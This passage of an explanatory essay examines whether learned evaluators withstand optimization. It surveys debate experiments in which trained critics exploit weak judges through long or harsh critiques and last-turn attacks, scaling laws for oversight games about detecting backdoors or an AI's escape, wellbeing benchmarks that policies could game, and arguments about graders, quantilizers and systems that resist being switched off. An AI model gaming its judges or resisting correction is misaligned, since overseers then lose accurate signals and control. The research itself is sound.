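A critic trained to convince the judge can also exploit the judge's errors. In early runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think training with debate will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

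Telling the critic to be honest made no difference after training, because the reward for winning votes outweighed the instructions. One version of the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, and another was told to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Both ended up pointing out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbling over the wording of problems.

Another experiment suggests that even a critic that can tell right solutions from wrong ones may struggle to convey this to a judge. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to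 learn from. The judge often failed to recognize a flaw after the critic pointed it out, which is a problem for debate because the method relies on a weak judge being able to do this.

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in a similar experiment. Their policy had 30 billion parameters and their weaker judge had 8 billion. The critic learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with a solution and then attacked it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The same tactics also worked on a stronger judge, but more slowly.

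The solver's accuracy still rose, and with the weaker judge it rose further than in training without a critic. Even a solver that usually loses can gain a little by giving a better answer. Wells and colleagues illustrated this with one run of each kind, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues add that the policy could already solve most of the problems, and believe this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. For the town, wrongly rejecting plans is a safer failure than approving the sedative, but an evaluator that rejects every plan is useless.

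It is also unclear whether the critic needs to train along with the solver. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn were no better than having no critic. Gould and colleagues (2026) selected the best of many samples instead of training, and found that a critic's comments helped but optimizing the critic added little.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how well a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones, first when the solver argued for its own answer unopposed and then when a critic also took part. They did not train a policy. They used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The last column of the table gives the change in a 0-to-100 score that weights the judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally.

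| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Problems the solver gets right alone | Problems the judge gets right alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% | 59% | 1.4 |
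| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In the three pairs where the critic helped, most of the benefit came from catching wrong answers. The judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before.

A large gap in ability did not prevent a judge from benefiting from a critic. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles itself but gained as much as a judge that was nearly as good as its solver. Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairs from the others. The critic had to be better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge had to check the critic's claims itself. gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts it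 reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one, when it mostly summarized what the critic had said. There were only five pairs, so these conditions could simply reflect which models were more capable overall.

A single critique provided all the benefit, and further replies changed almost no verdicts. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' result for their ordinary judge. But Elasky and colleagues point out that better verdicts on a fixed set of answers don't guarantee that a policy trained on those verdicts will improve, or that the judge will stay accurate during that training.

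A judge may also be too weak to benefit from debate. After adding mathematics problems, the same researchers concluded in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate helps only once the judge's ability passes a threshold. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a similar pattern for one pair of models. The weakest judge did 6.3% better when the two models worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, but stronger judges did about 3% better with debate. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge benefited from additional debate, but it was still a fairly capable model that was allowed little reasoning.

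### Rating overseers like chess players

Developers may eventually need to oversee systems far more capable than any judge they trust. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often this would succeed. They had language models play games in which one side tries to deceive and the other to detect the deception. Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. If the overseer's rating is G and the deceiver's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

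1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time, and with a rating 400 points lower it wins one time in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people compare different models' answers. They assumed that skill in a role rises in a straight line with general ability, except where a model is too weak to play at all or already plays perfectly. The slope can differ between overseer and deceiver. The last column of the table gives the estimated success rate when the deceiver is 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability.

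| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | Both sides improve, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseers improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Both sides improve, the deceiver faster | 10.0% |
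| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | Overseers improve, deceivers hardly at all | 9.4% |

The 51.7% figure for debate is close to chance, even though it looks much better than the rest. A judge that guesses at random would be right half the time.

The slopes show what happens if both sides grow more capable while the gap between them stays the same, a comparison similar to the one Garfinkel and Dafoe made with military budgets. In three of the games, this helps the overseer. In two of those three, the overseer's general ability mattered and the deceiver's hardly did, which fits Haosen Wang's evidence that a judge's own quality protects it more than its lead over the policy does. Debaters' results may fail to improve simply because each debater's opponent is improving too.

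### Chains of overseers

The success rates in the table already account for a common proposal to bridge a large capability gap in small steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the whole chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for its steps.

Suppose the final system is 1,200 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, both roles have a slope of 1, and the game favours overseers by 400 points when the two sides are equally capable. The formula then gives these results:

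| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 400 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 200 | 76% | 19% |
| 12 | 100 | 85% | 14% |

Smaller steps are individually safer, but a longer chain has more chances to fail. In this example, six steps are best. They raise the chance of success from 1% to 19%, though the chain still fails about four times out of five.

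A chain helps only if the game favours the overseer to begin with. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, an overseer facing a gap of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two. Engels and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which its skill grows faster than the deceiver's. The success rates in the earlier table are for the best number of steps in their four games, and they fall further as the gap widens.

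Developers would also have to succeed repeatedly. If oversight succeeds 99% of the time and each failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure drops to about half after 69 attempts.

These numbers are not forecasts for real systems. The researchers instructed the models to deceive but did not train them to. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because more of their altered programs worked as required. Among programs that worked, the overseer was no more likely to miss a backdoor written by a stronger model. The success rates are also extrapolated from straight lines fitted to a limited range of models, and Chatbot Arena partly measures how much people like a model's answers.

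The calculation treats the steps as independent, which may be optimistic when each overseer helps train the next. A flaw that one overseer misses could pass to its successor, which would then have trouble noticing it in the model after that. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors might build up or shrink along a real chain. The small judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment seem to have inherited weaknesses from the larger judge they learned from.

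## Does the evidence carry over to human wellbeing?

In Go and mathematics, researchers could count an evaluator's mistakes because every game has a result and every problem has an answer. Researchers have also built evaluators for wellbeing, but these are simpler than the one in the town, and their published scores don't show how accurate they would be if a planner optimized against them.

### What existing evaluators can do

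The evaluator most similar to the town's comes from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). One part of the dataset covers utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing. This part has about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other for the person living through it. A language model is trained to give the more pleasant scenario a higher score. The best model of the time ranked 81.9% of ordinary test pairs correctly, where guessing would get half. It ranked 67.4% correctly on a harder test, which filtered out pairs that were easy for trained models.

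Some of the learned scores were absurd, such as a higher score for $100,000 than for $101,000. These errors hardly matter when comparing everyday scenarios, but a planner that could choose any amount would pick whichever one the model overrated. A current language model would probably do much better on both tests.

In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) used a dataset of 26,670 silent clips, each about 14 seconds long, to train video models to predict which of two clips people find more pleasant to watch. The best model ranked 86.7% of pairs correctly, but it put lists of three or four clips entirely in the right order only 44.6% of the time. A planner needs to find the best of thousands of options. The model also predicts viewers' feelings rather than how well anyone's life goes, and the researchers discourage using the data in real applications because the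 raters may not represent other cultures.

They kept a pair only if at least eight of nine raters agreed on it. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS with 19,529 examples about wellbeing, also leaves out examples that split its raters. These accuracies were therefore measured on cases where people already agree.

Newer benchmarks use language models as judges, but the judges score chatbots' advice, not people's wellbeing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tests 28 chatbots on 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three-quarters of the questions have a known right answer. For the rest, judges such as GPT-4o mini mark the chatbot's advice against 25 yes-or-no criteria. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100.

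The *FAI Insights Report* (2026) from Gloo, the company behind the benchmark, gives June 2026 results for 36 models, with the leaders scoring 83 or 84. These scores may not mean that chatbots have improved much, because the two editions of the benchmark probably use different scales. The average score for faith was 35 in the 2025 paper and 79 in the company's results that December.

The judges seem lenient. The very small model Llama 3.2 1B got 23% of the health questions with known answers right, about what guessing among four options would give, while o3 got 78%. Yet the judges gave Llama's health advice 88 points and o3's 92. These scores may be fair, because a model can do badly on anatomy questions and still give sensible general advice. But Hilliard and colleagues had not yet compared the judges' scores with human ratings.

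*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) did compare four strong LLM judges with human experts, across 70,000 ratings of replies to people seeking support. The judges' scores were systematically too high. They were reliable on how informative a reply was, less precise on empathy, and somewhat unreliable on safety.

### What would happen under optimization

None of these scores comes from training a model against the evaluator. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* left robustness to attack for future work. Mazeika and colleagues mention earlier research that used wellbeing scores to steer agents, but steering alone doesn't test for overoptimization.

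Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative*, the benchmark's website, encourages developers to optimize models toward flourishing scores. Models optimized this way might learn to exploit the scoring. The medical policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained are reasonable evidence of this risk, because they learned to exploit a checklist graded by GPT-4o-mini, which is still one of the two judges in Gloo's June results.

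Like the medical checklist, the one in the 2025 flourishing benchmark also gives little weight to avoiding faults, except for promoting harmful behaviour. The raw score runs from −103 to 32.5, and promoting harmful behaviour deducts 100 points, so all other faults together can deduct only 3, or about 9 on the final scale of 100. A policy trained on this checklist might well learn to write longer and fuller advice that is less accurate, as the medical policies did.

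The questions with known answers do limit what a policy could gain this way. Each area's score is the geometric mean of the share of right answers and two judged scores. If Llama's health advice had earned a perfect 100 on both judged scores, its total for health would still have been only

(23 × 100 × 100)^(1/3) ≈ 61.

A description of somebody's life has no part that an answer key could mark.

### A life with every sign of friendship

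Suppose the town wants its residents to be less lonely. One plan hires three visitors for Ruth, an 81-year-old widow. They come every Tuesday to play cards, remember her birthday and laugh at her stories, but none of them likes her or would come unpaid. Ruth never finds out that they are paid, but the evaluator's description includes this fact. Another plan starts a lunch club, where Ruth makes two real friends. They sometimes quarrel with her, and one moves away after three years.

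Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. According to the pleasure theory, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, so Ruth is probably better off with the visitors, who never quarrel or move away. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, she is worse off with them, because she wants friends and only believes she has some. According to objective-goods theories, certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. She is worse off with the visitors by that standard too.

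The planner could go further and gradually teach Ruth not to mind whether the people who keep her company are paid. She would then have what she wants but still have no friend.

| Standard | Lunch club | Secretly paid visitors | Paid visitors, once Ruth no longer minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Good | Better | Better |
| Satisfied preferences | Good | Worse | Good, if her new wishes count |
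| Objective goods | Good | Worse | Worse |
| Evaluator that relies on visible signs | Good | Better | Better |

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974 with the experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He expected most people to refuse it. But no such machine exists, so nobody has to rate a life in one, and in ordinary lives the three standards mostly agree. For example, people with friends usually enjoy them and want them.

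Ratings of ordinary lives are therefore weak evidence of which standard an evaluator has learned. Suppose that in 990 of 1,000 rated lives, the signs of friendship correctly show whether the person has friends. An evaluator that looks only at the signs is then right about friendship 99% of the time. The planner breaks this connection, because signs of friendship are easier to supply than friends. An evaluator that looks only at the signs would rank the visitors above the lunch club, because the visitors never miss a Tuesday.

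Existing evaluators would probably favour the visitors. ETHICS and the video dataset both train models on how pleasant something is, which builds in something close to the pleasure theory. The flourishing benchmark starts from a list of goods that nearly everyone wants for their own sake, but Ruth would fully meet its definition of good relationships, which is being "content with friendships and relationships" and finding them as satisfying as one would want.

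A good language model might well judge Ruth's case correctly if asked about it directly, since many novels feature false friends and the description mentions the money. But the planner can change the plan so that the visitors start as employees and grow a little fond of her, or are neighbours who pay less rent for as long as they keep visiting. Thoughtful people would disagree about how much friendship such cases involve, but the evaluator still has to score each one.

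### What Go and mathematics have that wellbeing lacks

The capture of KataGo's ring showed that its network had been wrong. There may be no such sign if the evaluator is wrong about Ruth, who says in every survey that she is content and whose family see her laughing. If the town repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with plans like this one, it would see the evaluator's score rise but would have no gold-standard curve to show that anything had gone wrong. The town could still catch some failures, such as injuries or residents trying to leave.

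People can also disagree about the standard for wellbeing, whereas everyone accepts the same rules in Go. Gloo scores chatbots under a general rubric and a Christian one. The average faith score is 80 under the general rubric and 50 under the Christian one. GPT OSS 120B beats GPT-5 Mini 84 to 82 overall under the general rubric but loses 70 to 78 under the Christian one, so a developer choosing the higher scorer would pick a different model under each rubric. A more capable judge might apply either rubric more faithfully, but the developer would still have to decide which one to use.

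Scores can change even when the rubric stays the same. Several of GPT OSS 120B's answers about faith scored 0 in December and 70 or more in June, although its public weights don't change by themselves. Gloo saw differences in the answers but couldn't explain all the shifts in the judging, and warns that the judge models may have changed without notice.

The town could try to avoid choosing between theories by requiring a plan to do well on all of them. Suppose that once Ruth no longer minds, the paid visitors score 100 for pleasure, 100 for satisfied wishes and 30 for objective goods, while the lunch club scores 75 on each. The visitors have the higher ordinary average, 77 to 75, but the club has the higher geometric mean, 75 to 67, because a low score on any one theory pulls the geometric mean down further. Using the geometric mean therefore offers some protection, but only if the evaluator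 detects that the friendship is missing, since an evaluator that relies on the signs would give the visitors 100 on all three theories.

Hard optimization also leads to lives that nobody has rated. Rings were rare in KataGo's training, but they were still arrangements of stones on a known board, and most of the wrong solutions that fooled Wang's judges were ordinary ones with a small mistake. The ways people might live have no comparable limit, and technology keeps adding more, such as life with artificial companions or with a drug that removes loneliness without providing company.

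People asked to rate such lives may get them wrong too, which limits what retraining can correct. The plan can even change the ratings, whereas no move in Go can change the rules that decide who has won. Ruth might have hated the idea of paid company beforehand and be quite happy with it two years later. Her earlier opinion isn't necessarily more reliable, because people who leave a strict sect also come to approve of a life they would once have rejected, and few would say they were right the first time.

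### What makes wellbeing easier

The town doesn't need the best possible plan. A lunch club, a choir or a move nearer to her sister could each make Ruth less lonely. Suppose 30% of the planner's drafts are good and score above 80, one in 10,000 is bad but gets the top score, and the rest score badly. If the town accepts the first draft that scores above 80, the chance that it has picked a bad one is about one in 3,000. If it compares 10,000 drafts and takes the highest score, that chance rises to about 63%. Accepting the first draft above 80 helps less if the planner has trained against the evaluator, because its drafts may already exploit the evaluator's errors. It also helps less if the town sets a goal that few plans can meet, such as ending loneliness altogether.

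Before hiring anybody, the town can also ask Ruth whether she would mind if her visitors were paid. Her answer would matter a great deal on the preference theory, and the evaluator didn't have it. The town can try a plan in one care home and stop if residents dislike it. It could also reject any plan that works only if the people in it don't know about it, which would exclude the secretly paid visitors but not the version in which Ruth has stopped minding. But Hilliard and colleagues note that flourishing is gradual, so a trial would have to follow people for a long time to find out whether advice helps them flourish.

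Some of the most discouraging results about images and text also have little bearing on evaluating people's lives. Attackers in those experiments changed pixels or added meaningless tokens, which altered only the evaluator's input. If descriptions of lives are true and the planner doesn't write them, the planner can change that input only by changing how people would live, so it can't raise its score by adding meaningless text.

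But those small changes also helped the defenders, because they rarely altered the right label. A small change to the description of a life can alter it. Whether Ruth's visitors are paid is one line in a long description, yet it may determine whether she has any friends. Moving her to a similar flat across town would change many more lines and perhaps nothing important. The town therefore can't label a new life by how closely its description resembles an old one.

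### Which findings carry over

The arithmetic of selection applies to wellbeing as to anything else, because it depends on how common the evaluator's errors are and how hard the planner searches. We lack an estimate of how common those errors are for wellbeing. The gap between static accuracy and robustness probably carries over too, because researchers found it in Go networks, mathematics judges and story judges, which have little in common apart from being learned.

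Larger judges usually withstood optimization for longer in mathematics, and this should carry over in part. An evaluator may misjudge Ruth's life because it overlooks the payments or misses what they imply, and a larger one should do this less often. But an evaluator may also misjudge her life because its raters treated being content as the same thing as doing well. A larger evaluator trained on the same ratings would only reproduce their view more accurately. Suppose oversights cause errors on 10% of unfamiliar lives and the raters' view causes errors on another 5%. An evaluator that makes a tenth as many oversights reduces the total from 15% to 6%, but eliminating oversights entirely would still leave 5%. Most of the experiments on judges couldn't detect errors that came from the raters, because the gold standard was correct by definition.

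Critics should also help, though less than they do in mathematics. A critic who points out that 5, 8 and 28 add up to 41 settles the question. But if a critic points out that Ruth's visitors are paid, the planner can truthfully reply that she is happier than she has been in years, and the evaluator, who now has all the facts, still has to decide how much each one matters.

The win rates against KataGo don't predict how often a wellbeing evaluator would be fooled, because KataGo's opponent could hardly win without exploiting its flaws. But they are still enough reason not to trust a wellbeing evaluator just because it agrees with people about ordinary lives.

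The short-story experiment by Raychev and colleagues may be the closest comparison, because story quality, like wellbeing, has no answer key. Their gold-standard model compared only two stories at a time, so it couldn't detect that a policy kept using the same opening line. An evaluator that scores one life at a time has the same limitation. It might rightly give a high score to a day with lunch at the club and cards afterwards, and the planner could then arrange the same day for every resident in town.

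## Must the evaluator be robust at all?

Every remedy discussed so far tries to protect the evaluator from a planner that maximizes its score. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that developers should not set the two against each other at all. In the design he criticizes, one part of an AI system (the actor) proposes plans and another (the grader) scores them, like the town's planner and evaluator. Developers who build an actor to get the highest possible grade also build it to look for plans that fool the grader, because such plans can outscore any honest one.

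Turner imagines a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school and who can choose what he will care about. She could make him an "evaluation-child," who wants to do whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or a "value-child," who wants to work hard and behave well.

At first the two boys act alike. As evaluation-child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher marks to plans that keep him near the gym. Once he is far cleverer than she is, he works out exactly how she judges plans. He might find that his model of her gives a rating of 10 million, instead of the usual 8 or 9, to a plan to scribble strange runes on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees. Value-child has no reason to write the runes, because writing them isn't hard work.

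Evaluation-child doesn't tamper with his mother's judgement, because he consults only his own model of it. The grader need not exist. A plan could be graded by the opinion Albert Einstein would have reached after thinking about it for a while.

Turner also thinks the problem would be just as bad for simple goals, such as making diamonds, planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe, so he doesn't blame the complexity of human values. He gave about a 95% chance that developers will fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are guesses, though no later experiment has shown a judge to be secure.

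His alternative is an agent that itself cares about the right things. He argues that such an agent can have imperfect values because it doesn't search for flaws in them. Two diamond fanatics may disagree about whether pink or white stones are better, but both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. An agent that instead cares about high estimates of how many diamonds it will make would look for ways to raise the estimates.

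By this argument, a planner that cared about the town's residents would not look for something like the sedative. If the idea came up, the planner would reject it because it knows what sedation does to people. It could still make mistakes, and somebody could fool it with false information.

### Who would attack the evaluator?

A related online discussion asked whether an AI system's safety measures need to withstand an adversary at all. A public chatbot's do, because some users try to make it misbehave. But if a system without hostile users is trying to get around its own safety measures, its developers have already made a serious mistake, and strengthening the measures may not be the right way to fix it.

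One answer was that the adversary is the system's own planning, which searches for the plans that score highest on its internal measure of value, including plans whose scores are far too high.

A defender of Turner's view replied that sensible agents don't plan this way. A person plans a route to a bar or a way to get promoted, and doesn't ask which imaginable plan would produce the strongest feeling of approval. An agent that learned to value diamonds would similarly study geology or visit jewellers.

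But suppose the agent's idea of a diamond also covers a fake that is much easier to make, which the participants called a "liemond". The defender expected the agent to keep making diamonds, because everything it had learned was about how to get them. His opponent expected any good planner to discover the easier method eventually. By its own standards, the agent would have found a clever way to make more diamonds, so it would not think it had fooled itself.

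The experiments lend some support to each side. KataGo's misjudgement of rings hardly mattered in self-play, where neither player was optimizing to exploit it. But best-of-n sampling doesn't search for flaws either, and it still led to overoptimization once there were enough answers. An agent can therefore be safe with a flawed measure of value if it considers few options and the measure rarely misjudges them. Turner similarly says that if he is grumpy while considering one of three research directions, he may choose the wrong one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal.

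### How the pressure returns

Turner's argument is about what a trained agent aims at. He says he doesn't object to people grading an agent's behaviour during training, because a reward can change how an agent thinks without becoming what it wants. But most of the experiments with judges were about training, and training made exploits more common even though nobody had given the policies a desire for high scores.

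One critic used this to argue that Turner had moved the problem to an earlier stage. Suppose an agent holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera. If the trainers think the diamonds are real and reward the agent, they teach it to value pictures of diamonds. The mother could likewise end up with a boy who values challenges that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Both agents will use all their intelligence to pursue the wrong thing, even though neither is trying to fool anyone.

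Turner's design would still make the evaluator's job easier. An evaluator used only in training has to be right about what the agent does in training, whereas one that supplies the agent's goal has to be right about every plan the agent will ever consider. The critic doubted this advantage would last as the agent became smarter. He compared it to letting people edit their own brains, and thought many would carelessly destroy themselves.

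An agent that cares about people still has to do some evaluation, because it has to compare its options. Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, and adopts one if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. The critic thought this looked like the design Turner had rejected, with a search separate from a measure of value.

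Turner answered that the two parts are not independent. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because they have spent their lives caring about different things. An agent with a history of making diamonds would rarely come up with a plan to trick its own judgement. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that their policy exploited only patterns it already sometimes produced. But Turner's answer makes safety depend on the agent's training history, and the critic had asked Turner to explain how the agent would get the right one.

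An agent might also choose to start maximizing. Another critic imagined value-child moving in with a grandmother who never disciplines him. The habits that kept him working at school no longer help, so he has to adopt hard work as an explicit goal and plan for it. The critic expected a sufficiently thoughtful agent to do this with all its values, eventually combine them into one goal, and maximize that goal. Turner expects a thoughtful agent to know that very wide searches turn up plans that fool it, and to avoid such searches for its own sake. Even if he is right, the agent would be protecting its own values, which may not be the ones its developers intended.

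For wellbeing, the outcome depends on whether a small error in the agent's values is like preferring pink diamonds to white ones or like preferring pictures of diamonds to real ones. An agent trained on ordinary lives could come to care about contentment instead of wellbeing, and it would then send Ruth the secretly paid visitors even though nobody had fooled it.

Turner has proposed instilling the right values by taking a model that already understands the world and rewarding it when it collects diamonds, but he acknowledges that his proposal leaves questions open. Nobody has shown that it would work for diamonds, let alone wellbeing. One supporter conceded in the discussion that Turner's approach isn't obviously the more promising one, but still preferred it on balance.

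### Choosing at random from the best

The town could instead keep its flawed evaluator and search less hard. Jessica Taylor worked out a precise version of this idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a machine that is told to make money on the stock market and pursues that goal without regard for whether it causes a crash.

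Taylor's agent, a quantilizer, needs a supply of ordinary options, such as the plans experienced care managers would write. It ranks them by the evaluator's score and then picks one at random from the top fraction q. If D(x) is the probability that an ordinary planner would choose plan x, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

P(x) = D(x) / q if x is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

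The quantilizer makes no plan or group of plans more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. It imitates the care managers when q = 1 and becomes a maximizer as q approaches zero.

Suppose the evaluator gives a false top score to one ordinary plan in a million, and the town sets q to one in a thousand. Among a billion ordinary plans, about 1,000 are bad plans with a top score. The top thousandth contains a million plans, including all 1,000 bad ones. A random choice from this group is bad one time in a thousand, whereas the highest-scoring plan of the billion would almost certainly be bad.

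The town was already quantilizing when it accepted the first draft for Ruth that scored above 80. About 30% of drafts passed, so q was about 0.3, and a bad plan became only about three times as likely.

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single output can become. This is stricter than a KL penalty, which limits only an average and so can let a very rare output become common. With q = 0.001, a quantilizer could raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion output to at most one in a million.

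Taylor also proved that no other rule that makes options at most 1/q times as likely achieves a higher expected score, according to *when to use quantilization*, a discussion of her results.

The guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary plans are. Turner asks where safe ones would come from and how anyone would choose q. If the plans come from a planner that has already trained against the evaluator, one in a hundred might contain something like the sedative. With q = 0.001, every plan the town might pick could then be a bad one.

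The town must also apply the rule to whole plans. If the planner builds a plan in ten steps and picks each from the top tenth of ordinary steps, each step is at most ten times as likely as usual, but the complete plan can be ten billion times as likely. The risk accumulates each time a town uses the method, as it does with repeated oversight.

### What the restraint costs

*explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, describes the method as giving up some capability for greater safety, with q adjusted to how much risk the user will tolerate. The loss of capability is easy to calculate if the evaluator's other errors are normally distributed and as large as the differences in true value (σ = 1 in the earlier calculation). The second column of the table gives the average true value of the chosen plan in standard deviations, ignoring the rare false top scores. The last column gives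 the largest possible chance of choosing a plan with a false top score, if one ordinary plan in a million has one.

| Chosen from the top | Average true value | Largest chance of a false top score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.24 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 3.50 | Certain |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the risk by ten but adds less benefit than the previous cut. If the town chooses from the top 0.1%, it gets about two-thirds of the last row's benefit with a thousandth of the risk.

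The trade-off is much worse for problems that ordinary plans almost never solve, because the limit applies to good plans as well as bad ones. If one ordinary research proposal in a billion would lead to a cure for dementia, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would choose such a proposal at most one time in a million. People want very capable AI systems partly to solve problems like this. One critic called quantilizers a failure for a related reason. He calculated that a quantilizer does about as well as a perfect optimizer that must describe its strategy in log₂(1/q) bits, which is only about ten bits when q = 0.001.

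Competition also discourages restraint. Suppose two companies sell care plans, and one of them starts choosing from the top 0.01% instead of the top 0.1%. Its plans get higher scores and are usually better, so customers see the benefit. The risk of a bad plan has risen tenfold, to as much as one in a hundred, but most customers will never see one. The more cautious company could lose its customers before anything went wrong at its rival.

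A mild search can also serve a harmful goal. Another critic pointed out that a machine meant to make only a few trillion paperclips might still fight people who tried to switch it off. A quantilizer avoids this only if such fights are rare in the ordinary behaviour it draws on.

### Should there be a general limit?

Maier and colleagues want a limit on optimization for all general-purpose AI systems. They observe that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. The model may be too small to represent the best solution, its training examples are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before reaching the best fit. The objective also leaves out some of what the developers want. They interpret the theorems about heavy tails to mean that further optimization eventually does harm if the gap between the objective and what the developers intended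 has a heavier tail than the intended goal.

Nobody can fully specify the intended goal, so nobody can measure that tail or find the breaking point in advance. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default, because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions the objective omits. They also expect autonomous systems to resist correction, since a system will usually achieve more of its goals if it stays switched on and keeps those goals. Because a loss of control might be permanent, they conclude that developers should stop optimization early or limit their models' capacity.

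The argument about the breaking point is convincing for wellbeing, because there is no gold standard to reveal that point. The claim about the default is weaker. It rests on theorems about particular distributions and on a judgement about which of those distributions real objectives resemble, and the open reward models tested so far mostly looked light-tailed.

Maier and colleagues recommend stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, but developers who can't locate the breaking point don't know how large a margin they have left. Quantilization depends instead on how often ordinary plans turn out terribly. That rate is hard to measure too, but towns have run care homes for generations, so there is at least a record to start from.

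Stopping early has some experimental support, because policies usually improved before they began to exploit their judges, and a developer who stopped near the peak would have kept most of the benefit. Restricting capacity has less support. In recent experiments with language models, larger policies mostly exploited their judges no more than smaller ones did. Smaller judges were usually easier to fool, so a limit that also covered evaluators could do harm. Neither restriction would stop the town from asking a modest planner for a billion drafts and carrying out the one with the highest score, so a useful limit would have to cover planning and sampling as well as training.

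The case for a strict limit is strongest when a mistake would be permanent. The town can close Ruth's lunch club the month after it goes badly, but it may be unable to undo a decision to sell its care homes and move every resident into a new kind of community. For a decision like this, it should demand a much smaller risk before it lets the planner search that hard.
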